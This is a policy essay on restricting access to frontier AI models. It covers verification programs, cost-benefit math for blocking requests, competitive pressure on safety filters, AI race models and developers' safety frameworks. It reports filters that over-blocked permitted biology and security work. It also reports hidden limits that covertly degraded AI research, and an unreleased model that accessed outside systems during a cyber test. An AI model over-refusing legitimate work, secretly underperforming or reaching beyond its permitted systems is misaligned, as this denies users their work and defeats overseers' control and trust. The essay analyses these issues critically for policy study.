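Distinguishing between source code and compiled programs also leaves a large gap. Open-source code is public, so an attacker can give it to Fable 5.1 as easily as a defender can. Log4Shell was a flaw in open-source software. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but an attacker who finds a flaw will not disclose it. The stronger argument for the change is that attackers could already use other models.

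The FDA's slow reclassification of contact lenses kept useful products off the market for years. Anthropic avoided that kind of delay, but it loosened the rule as it released a more capable model, without the long safety record the FDA had for a familiar product. Anthropic could make up for some of that missing experience by tracking how many flaws users find and fix, looking for attacks that began with a Fable search, and deciding in advance what would make it restore the block.

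### Products without a fixed purpose

The FDA can judge a heart valve's risks and benefits for its one purpose. Fable, by contrast, can help someone write a poem, prepare a tax return or attack a power station. Classifying it by its most dangerous use would make the controls far too strict for most users, but classifying it by its most common use would make them too weak for the few who are dangerous.

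Anthropic deals with this by classifying requests instead of the whole model. But the user states the purpose and can lie about it. The FDA has months to examine a device, while a classifier must assess a request almost immediately. Doctors also use devices for purposes the FDA has not approved, but they are licensed, and the person at risk is usually a patient who has agreed to the treatment.

The FDA faces the same difficulty with generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the agency's identified risks. For example, a conversation might begin with general information about diabetes and end with instructions to change an insulin dose. The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished product that patients or doctors use, not the underlying model alone, and to test whether the product stays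 within its intended use over a long conversation.

UpDoc shows how a company can limit a general model to a stated purpose. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared the product in December 2025 and that it uses a language model to talk to patients while a fixed protocol determines what it does. This design may be why MedTech Dive could still report in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

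Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest fixes for a person to review. Every business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, not just the vetted users of Mythos. Because Anthropic knows what the product is for, it can assess the risks much as the FDA would assess those of a device. But security testers who need working exploits can't get them from Claude Security, because it only suggests fixes.

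## Access for verified professionals

Security testers who need working exploits can apply for access to Mythos itself. Trusted access programs like Anthropic's reduce the usefulness lost to safety restrictions because they use evidence that a classifier rarely has, such as the user's employer, publication record or laboratory safety officer.

### How verification changes the decision

Suppose a model receives 5,000 questions about growing a virus, each from a different person, and 100 of those people are attackers. A needless block costs a researcher $84, and answering an attacker does $20,000 of expected harm. By the threshold formula, the developer should block any question with more than about a 1 in 240 chance of being harmful. These questions each have a 1 in 50 chance, so the developer should block them all.

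Now suppose the developer offers to verify its users, and half of the researchers but only 1% of the attackers can pass. The odds that a verified user is an attacker are:

odds after = odds before × (share of attackers who pass / share of researchers who pass)

The odds are 1/49 × 0.01/0.5, or 1 to 2,450. The developer should therefore answer a verified user's question even if it should block the same one from a stranger.

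| Policy | Researchers blocked | Attackers answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 100 | $2,000,000 |
| Block everyone | 4,900 | 0 | $411,600 |
| Answer only verified users | 2,450 | 1 | $225,800 |

Verification reduces the loss from blocking everyone by 45%, not counting the time spent on applications and reviews. It would be worthwhile as long as no more than ten of the 100 attackers got through.

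Verification doesn't help the researchers who can't pass it. With half of their colleagues verified, about 1 in 26 of the remaining questions comes from an attacker, up from 1 in 50. A good program therefore strengthens the case for blocking everyone outside it, so it matters more who can join.

### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single tier in October. Every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers relax only the cyber safeguards, so a security tester who asks about biological viruses still gets blocked.

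| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

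An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do red-team work. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own team needs evidence of the company's security program, confirmation that someone in authority approves each test, and proof of skill, such as certifications or a redacted report. Both must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

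Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a further approval, and it may show them only finished work that its staff have reviewed.

Anthropic retains enrolled users' data to monitor them, and by default people review whatever its automated systems flag. Some organizations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Every tier still bans some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

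The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but did not say how many. Life scientists can now apply for access to version 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Enrollment figures are better for Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with cyber defenders. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the program began in April with about 50 organizations, and that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic announced the expansion. If the original 50 found all of them, they averaged about 200 flaws each. Some of those flaws would have turned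 up anyway with older tools, so the count overstates what access to Mythos added.

How much an unverified user loses depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of command-line scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3%. On protein design, the same two models scored 85.1% and 82.6%. Unverified users may get worse results than these Opus scores, because the public version of Opus has safeguards.

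### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI relies even more on vetting for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block risky answers in real time. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. But trusted access is the primary safeguard, so an impostor who gets past the review faces fewer obstacles than if a classifier checked each answer.

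OpenAI reviews an organization's mission, planned use of the model, safety oversight and ability to control who logs in before approving it. It also verifies that a business is genuine. After approval, OpenAI looks for misuse with automated classifiers, account data and, where available, specialist reviewers. It can ask for more information, narrow access or revoke it.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is modestly more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5. It scored 63.2% on a test based on real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, but on fixing errors in published protocols it scored 36.4%, compared with 37.3%. For many approved scientists, fewer refusals may matter more than the higher scores.

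OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers, Discovery and Research, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of organizations.

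An organization that wants fewer restrictions on OpenAI's mainline models can apply through a separate program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the organization to name a person to watch for insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access without a refund. The organization must also cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in violation of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. This liability gives the organization a financial reason to supervise its staff, much as the threat of lawsuits seems to have made some device manufacturers more careful.

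OpenAI also sponsors access for groups that build defenses against pandemics. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names a few of the organizations the company works with, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a coalition that funds epidemic vaccines, but doesn't say how many there are. OpenAI also has a trusted access program for cybersecurity, along with a specialized model called GPT-6 Cyber.

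Google DeepMind used a simpler check when it released the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, in November 2024. It gave them to academics who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. The non-commercial condition probably did more to protect Google's own drug business than to prevent misuse.

### Compared with restricted drugs

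The AI programs share some features with the strictest drug programs, which certify prescribers and pharmacies and enroll patients in registries.

| | Restricted drugs | AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Prescribers, pharmacies and sometimes patients | Usually an organization, which then chooses its users |
| What the program checks | Mainly whether they understand the risk | Identity, purpose and computer security |
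| Check before each use | A pharmacist may have to see a form or test result | A classifier, or nothing |
| Records | Patients and sometimes their test results | Prompts and answers |
| Who sets the rules | The manufacturer, with the FDA's approval | The developer, sometimes with the government |

Doctors who prescribed clozapine had to pass a knowledge test because the main danger was that they would make a mistake. A knowledge test would do little to stop someone who wants to misuse an AI model, and might even be easier for him to pass if he is an expert. The test could still prevent accidents, such as a tester letting an AI agent attack the wrong company's network.

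Pharmacists provide a second check on the prescriber, and they usually don't work for the drug's manufacturer. AI access programs rarely have anyone in this role. The company that approves a customer also earns money from them, although it has a strong reason to avoid a scandal.

A registry can track patients' outcomes for months and show whether the drug caused harm. Logs of prompts and answers are more detailed, but they don't show what users did with the answers. A developer could fill part of this gap by asking a sample of approved laboratories for evidence of how they used the model.

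Under Anthropic's rule for firms that serve clients, a client gets the results of a security test without controlling Mythos, much as patients may receive natalizumab only at certified infusion centers and never take the drug home. Anthropic also announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that partners would build the model into their own defense tools. These routes can help many people who would never pass the review themselves.

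US drug law has a rule on access that the AI programs mostly lack. If a drug requires special training or certification, any willing provider from a remote area must be able to complete the requirement at reasonable cost through a widely available method, such as an online course or the mail. Defense Access comes closest to this standard. Anyone with an ID and a paid plan can apply online, and Anthropic tries to answer within two days. But a doctor who completes the course can expect the certificate, whereas an applicant to an AI program has no comparable right to approval.

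### Who is left out

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, only a set of US organizations could use it. A vaccine researcher in Kenya with excellent credentials had to use a weaker model because of where she worked. Anthropic responded that it was coordinating with the US government to admit partners in other countries as quickly as possible. It had already extended Glasswing to more than fifteen countries, and under its October rules it accepts passports and national identity cards from individuals. Location therefore now seems less of a barrier in cybersecurity than in biology.

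OpenAI's Academic Plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only laboratories at US universities. A foreign university can apply as an organization if it has a suitable business agreement, and the biodefense program accepts qualified applicants from anywhere. But a small laboratory abroad would have to persuade its university to sign an agreement or present its work as biodefense, while a similar laboratory in Ohio could apply on its own.

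Free access to a model does not solve the problem. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 seats to scientists around the world, many of them at no charge. Only heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions could sign up. Biologists and chemists who got a seat were still limited to Opus models for their research.

Small groups also have trouble with requirements written for large ones. OpenAI's biology terms include separating the duties of people with privileged access, which is hard in a laboratory of three. Applying takes roughly as much work for a small group as for a large one. If the application and security changes take 60 hours, that is less than an hour per person for a team of 75 but 20 hours per person for a team of three. The small laboratory might reasonably give up even if each member would gain as much from the model as someone on the larger team.

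To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and employ at least two testers with security certifications. Someone who works alone can still qualify through a registered firm with, for example, a recent credit for finding a security flaw. Individual applicants can get only Defense Access, which does not cover writing exploits. Independent biologists have even fewer options because OpenAI's biology programs are for organizations.

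Approved users also complain about blocks, and the companies largely acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", but defends putting safety first when work is dual-use. Anthropic warns that while it refines its filters, they may block permitted work even by approved security professionals. It also says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, though applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait.

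These delays can change who wins business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, so AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. If one testing firm gets Mythos in October and its rival waits until January, the rival may lose clients because of the delay. The first firm gains some of what the rival loses, but clients also lose if the rival was better or if less competition raises prices.

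Anthropic's basic defense of limited access, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, was that nobody had yet built cyber safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, so the alternative was no access. That was a good argument in the spring, but it is weaker when a qualified scientist asks why a US laboratory can use the model and hers can't. Anthropic could admit her by checking her credentials, without building a better classifier, though the check may be difficult for a company with few contacts in her country.

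### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A clozapine patient can accept the drug's risk for himself, but AI misuse could harm strangers who have no chance to refuse the risk. A virologist can sign an access agreement to establish that she is responsible for her account, but she cannot consent to the risk for those strangers.

The difference also affects how much the developer can rely on users to cooperate. Patients and doctors both want to avoid agranulocytosis, so most will do the blood test even when nobody enforces it. A would-be attacker gains nothing by following the rules, so he will follow them only while he thinks he would otherwise be caught.

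Past records are a better guide to a drug's side effects than to AI misuse, because attackers adapt. The rate at which clozapine destroys white blood cells does not depend on the FDA's rules, so decades of records help to predict next year's cases. If a developer opens a new trusted access program and sees no misuse for a year, attackers may not yet have found the member organization with the weakest security, which is the only one they need to get past.

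Security requirements matter as much as the first identity check, because approved accounts can be stolen. If 200 approved organizations have 25 users each, and each of those 5,000 accounts has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect five thefts that year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer accept such long-lived keys in that tier.

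Closing a stolen account helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. If an attacker needs Mythos for several hours to get through a network, the developer may be able to cut him off before he finishes. But a thief who gets a protocol from GPT-Rosalind can keep it after OpenAI revokes his access. This is the main weakness of relying on vetting and later review without real-time blocking. A classifier that stopped only the most dangerous answers would block little legitimate work and limit what a thief could take.

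Identity checks don't stop an insider who intends harm. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and US senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, although he died before a trial and some scientists doubt the case against him. A person in his position could have shown a real employer, a legitimate purpose and a strong publication record.

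An insider is also more dangerous than the average attacker because he has training and a laboratory. In the virus example, verification was worthwhile even if ten attackers got through, each causing $20,000 of expected harm. If an insider could do ten times as much harm, one among the 2,450 verified researchers would cancel almost the entire gain. A developer should therefore check the people with the most dangerous access individually, as well as the institution that employs them.

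### Controlled substances and dangerous pathogens

The rules on controlled substances such as opioids deal with some of these problems. Under a 1970 law, manufacturers, pharmacies and prescribers must register with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, and those who handle the drugs must account for their stock and report thefts. The rules are designed on the assumption that some people will lie to get the drugs and that some registered doctors will help them. States also keep databases that can show whether a patient has been getting the same drug from several doctors.

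A similar database for AI would let one developer see that another had banned an applicant. It would need a way to correct errors, because one company's mistaken ban could shut a researcher out everywhere. Registration doesn't always prevent misuse. During the opioid crisis, registered doctors and pharmacies supplied many of the pills that people misused. Counting stock can reveal missing drugs, but it wouldn't work for AI because a user can copy an answer without anything going missing.

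The US rules for laboratories that handle select agents, the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, are a closer model for biology. These laboratories must register with the government, keep the material secure and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and workers who handle the riskiest agents also undergo ongoing suitability assessments. The rules are meant to protect the public from theft of the material and misuse by insiders, and Congress tightened them after the anthrax letters.

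The select-agent rules would be far too strict for most AI users. A lab technician who wants help with a common blood test should not need an FBI check, and neither should a programmer looking for flaws in her own code. Even for dangerous work the rules fit imperfectly, because inspectors can visit a laboratory that stores a virus, while an approved user can reach a model from anywhere. They fit best for the most dangerous research, which the developer would otherwise block for everyone.

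Restricted drugs are still the better guide to how access rules affect honest users. Clozapine's program made treatment harder to get for people who had trouble with paperwork and appointments, and small laboratories face a similar problem with insider-risk policies. The legal guarantee for remote providers would also help these laboratories. A developer could offer a standard online application, help small groups share a security officer, and publish how many applicants it rejects by country and institution size.

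Anthropic could let someone outside the company review the applications it rejects. A person who fails the government's check for access to select agents can appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but they have to reapply to the company that rejected them.

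## Competitive pressure to loosen restrictions

A scientist whom Anthropic turns down can buy from another developer. Anthropic then loses the sale, while most of the harm its restriction prevents would have fallen on people unconnected to the company. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to restrict too little, especially if its customers can easily switch.

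Competition does not always loosen restrictions. After Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to export controls, Anthropic had reason to restrict more than the danger justified, because it could lose the whole product in another scandal. Competition probably weakens restrictions most where nobody could trace the resulting harm to one company's model.

### A two-company example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B sell equally good models with equally strict filters, and each makes a profit of $100 million a year. If only one of them loosens its filter, it takes $25 million of profit a year from the other. Each loosened filter also causes $100 million of expected harm a year. Each company bears $10 million of that harm through lawsuits, new regulation and public distrust of AI, and everyone else bears the other $80 million. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars.

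| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A 100, B 100 | A 65, B 115 |
| **A loosens** | A 115, B 65 | A 80, B 80 |

Company A makes $15 million more by loosening its restrictions, whatever company B does. The same is true of B, so both loosen and each makes $80 million, less than the $100 million each made before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out the benefit to users. If the looser filters are worth $60 million a year to each company's legitimate users, users gain $120 million, the harm is $200 million, and society is worse off. If they are worth $150 million, users gain $300 million and society gains $100 million. The companies loosen in both cases as long as the profits in the table stay the same, so a filter loosened under competition may or may not have been worth keeping.

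The result would change if a company that loosened its filter had to bear more than $25 million of the harm itself, or if customers didn't switch. It could also change if B responded quickly. If B copies A within three months, A gains just under $4 million in that time, then loses $20 million a year for as long as both filters stay loose. A would do better to leave its filter alone, provided it trusts B to do the same. A law that bound both companies would remove the need for that trust. The prospect of being copied deters only changes that a rival can see, and a company can let its detection of harmful requests get worse without anyone noticing.

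### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and the outcome depends entirely on how careful the winner was. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

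A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

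s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the risk of disaster these formulas give when μ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
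|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. The race is also more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so a team with a small lead takes few precautions.

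The danger falls if skill matters more than risk-taking. When two teams with an enmity of 1 each know only their own capability, raising the importance of skill, μ, from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from 67% to 33%. If skill matters enough and teams still know only their own capability, adding teams even reduces the risk, because only weak teams gamble and they seldom win.

These percentages are more useful for showing what makes a race worse than as estimates for a real market, where AI companies compete for customers year after year and several can do well at once. The result does not support keeping safeguards secret, because Armstrong and colleagues modeled knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not of their safeguards.

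### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost of offering a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how it interacts with the price of computing. In their model, each company buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. Its safety, expressed as the odds that it does not cause a disaster, is:

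safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Performance is B × (computing spent on performance)^β. A and B measure how efficiently the company produces safety and performance, respectively, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing. A high safety tax, θ, means that a stronger model is much harder to make safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its computing for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster halve from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and the chance falls to 82%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 93%. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical companies, more expensive computing makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

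They also found that a very large subsidy for one company's computing can bring the risk close to zero, because that company can then win easily and spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk. Subsidizing the company most worried about a disaster can also increase it, because the less careful rival may reduce its safety efforts to keep up.

The results come from solving the model for many combinations of values, not from a proof, and companies in the model choose only once. The finding about large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If companies want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, the favored company may use its advantage to move faster instead.

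OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). With the same number of chips, a company with this overhead gets about 17% less done than a rival without it. Anthropic's newer misuse classifiers add only about 1%, which gives a rival much less of an advantage.

### What developers' frameworks allow

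In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line. In the full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company promises to confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and to lower its own safeguards only if three conditions hold:

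- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but the least careful developer still determines how far everyone else can loosen theirs. If one company stops 20% of attacks, OpenAI could go from stopping 90% to stopping 25% and still keep its promise. The first condition may not prevent this, because loosening a filter adds little risk when attackers can already use the rival's model.

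Even without using this clause, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that judgment.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

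Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

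The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, but adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

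The new policy is weaker on pausing but firmer on some filters. Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. Other promises depend on rivals' progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, it will delay that model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be.

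Google considers rivals' models in its normal assessments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) says that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The framework doesn't require Google to announce when it relies on this reasoning or to stay more protective than its rivals. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that Google already argued in the September 2025 version that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them.

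All three companies now treat safety as partly a shared problem, which it is, and each has given itself some room to do less when others do less. But a written exception doesn't show that a company has used it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause shows that OpenAI was not thinking only about its rivals. The company was also preparing a new version of its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any such frontier training run.

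### The backlash to Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, so it had a strong reason to care what customers thought. The hidden limits on AI research drew the angriest reaction. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling" and the company "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

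The biology filter annoyed a wider group. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the excessive blocking as a running joke and reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic made the hidden limits visible within two days and narrowed the biology filter within two months. The complaints clearly hastened the first change but may have had less influence on the second. On launch day, before most of the complaints, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the company was working to block fewer harmless requests.

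Neither Goldman nor The Next Web gives figures on how many users switched to a less restricted model, and complaints are a poor measure of switching. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Fable outperformed basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin", so annoyed customers may have had nothing better to switch to. Most blocked users of Anthropic's apps also got an answer from Opus, which kept them with the company. Someone who moved to an open-weight model would have avoided the filter but, judging by AISI's cyber tests, given up four to seven months of progress.

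Anthropic could measure the effect with its own records. Among customers who canceled in June, it could compare the shares of biologists and programmers who returned after August 7, when it narrowed the filter. If a much larger share of biologists returned, the old filter had probably been driving them away. If few biologists returned, either the filter had cost Anthropic little business or the change was too small to help professionals. A survey of those who left could distinguish between these explanations and show which models they now use.

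### Better precision or lower standards

A company that loosens a filter under commercial pressure can truthfully announce that it blocks fewer harmless requests, even if it now also misses more dangerous ones. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the company could replace its filter with either of two others.

| Filter | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
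|---|---|---|
| Old | 9,999 | 1 |
| New, more precise | 1,500 | 1 |
| New, lower standard | 1,500 | 10 |

Both new filters cut false positives by 85%. An outsider can tell them apart by asking whether each still detects harmful requests at the same rate as before, and whether anyone outside the company checked.

A company could pass this test by changing its definition of harm. If it decides that a kind of request is no longer dangerous, blocking those requests no longer counts as correct detection, and the old filter looks less precise. The test therefore has to use the same requests before and after the change, with labels assigned beforehand. The company may have good reasons for the new definition, but it should defend them separately.

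The test requests should include disguised ones, because a filter with a narrower safety margin might still catch every openly dangerous question but miss more of those an attacker has reworded. The test also needs enough requests. If a filter catches all of 300 independent harmful requests, its true miss rate is probably below 1%, but if it catches all of 30, the rate could still be almost 10%.

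Anthropic's biology update clearly reduced false positives, since it cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and nearly all of those had probably been harmless. The evidence on detection is weaker because Anthropic did its own checks and published no catch rate. Outside experts gave useful comments on the new rules, but the announcement mentions no outside test of how well the finished classifier applies them.

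The update still probably improved precision more than it lowered standards. Anthropic kept blocking professional research, which biologists most wanted it to allow. A company simply giving in to its customers would have been more likely to start there. But anyone who wants to rule out a small loss of protection has to rely on Anthropic's word.

The cybersecurity change in September cut interventions by 60%, partly through a more accurate filter and partly by allowing searches of source code. By the old definition, allowing those searches lowered a standard. That decision may have been justified, but the 60% figure is not evidence that it was.

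Anthropic kept restricting the same work when it made its hidden research limits visible, so that change was neither kind of loosening. It did lower a standard when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it said so openly, which at least gave outsiders a chance to dispute the decision.

### "Others already offer it"

A company under competitive pressure can argue that its restriction prevents no harm because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This can be correct for a single company at a given time. The argument follows from the definition of marginal harm, and Anthropic found support for it when every weaker model it tested could write the same exploit as Fable.

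The argument that withholding a skill prevents nothing once a competitor offers it fails as a rule for the whole industry. Suppose a hacking skill causes $10 million of harm a year if any of three companies offers it. Once one company does, neither of the others can prevent any harm by withholding it, but all three could have prevented the full $10 million by withholding it together.

Before any company has released the restricted capability, the harm that one company's restriction prevents depends on whether the others keep theirs. If each of the other two has an independent 90% chance of staying strict, the restriction prevents on average 0.9 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $8.1 million, in harm. If the chance is 50%, it prevents only $2.5 million. A company that expects its rivals to loosen their restrictions therefore has less reason to keep its own, and if it loosens first, its rivals have less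 reason to stay strict.

Small steps can have a similar result. In the earlier example of network break-ins, AI added $12 million of damage a year by raising criminals' success rate from 2% to 5%. Suppose that increase came from six releases by different companies, each adding half a percentage point. Each company compares its model with what is already available and reports $2 million of added harm a year, so each assessment shows only a sixth of the total.

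A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic used one in its May 2025 policy, measuring help with weapons against what attackers could do with the online resources of 2023, to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. For help with new chemical and biological weapons, its 2026 policy still gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

A fixed baseline, by contrast, can overstate danger. It would count help with a famous software flaw as dangerous long after every scanner could detect it, and a filter based on it would block harmless users with no benefit. The current baseline is therefore better for deciding whether to block a request, while the fixed one is better for tracking how much danger the industry has created. If the total danger keeps rising while each company reports adding only a little, that is evidence for common rules.

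It also matters whether the rival can reverse its release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, so other developers' restrictions on the same skill will then prevent little harm. A company that sells access to a closed model can tighten its filter later, but it has less reason to if all its competitors have already copied the weaker filter.

### When strict restrictions help a company

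Safety doesn't always lose customers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the safety tax can be close to zero or even negative. Self-driving cars might be an example, because few people would buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. They offer this as a theoretical possibility, without sales data.

The self-driving car also protects its buyer, and customers have a similar reason to pay for an AI agent that won't delete their files or leak their contracts. But a customer gains little more than everyone else does from a filter that stops someone else from making a weapon. The self-driving car is therefore weaker evidence about misuse filters than about reliability. A business may still prefer a supplier with good filters if it fears that the government will otherwise take the model away, as happened to Fable's users in June.

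Restrictions can also help a company by holding back its competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said Fable's "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The limits on AI research were especially open to this charge because they hindered Anthropic's rivals, among others. Anthropic defended them by saying it did not want to speed up the developers most willing to violate its terms. Both explanations could be true, much as a drug's safety program can protect patients while its manufacturer uses it to deny samples to generic competitors.

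Outsiders have more reason to suspect a commercial motive behind a restriction if the company exempts itself, if the restriction hinders rivals more than attackers, or if the company opposes letting anyone else decide who qualifies for an exception. Howard's complaint is about the first of these. The company might reply that it can supervise its own researchers but not outside researchers, which is reasonable only if it does supervise its own.

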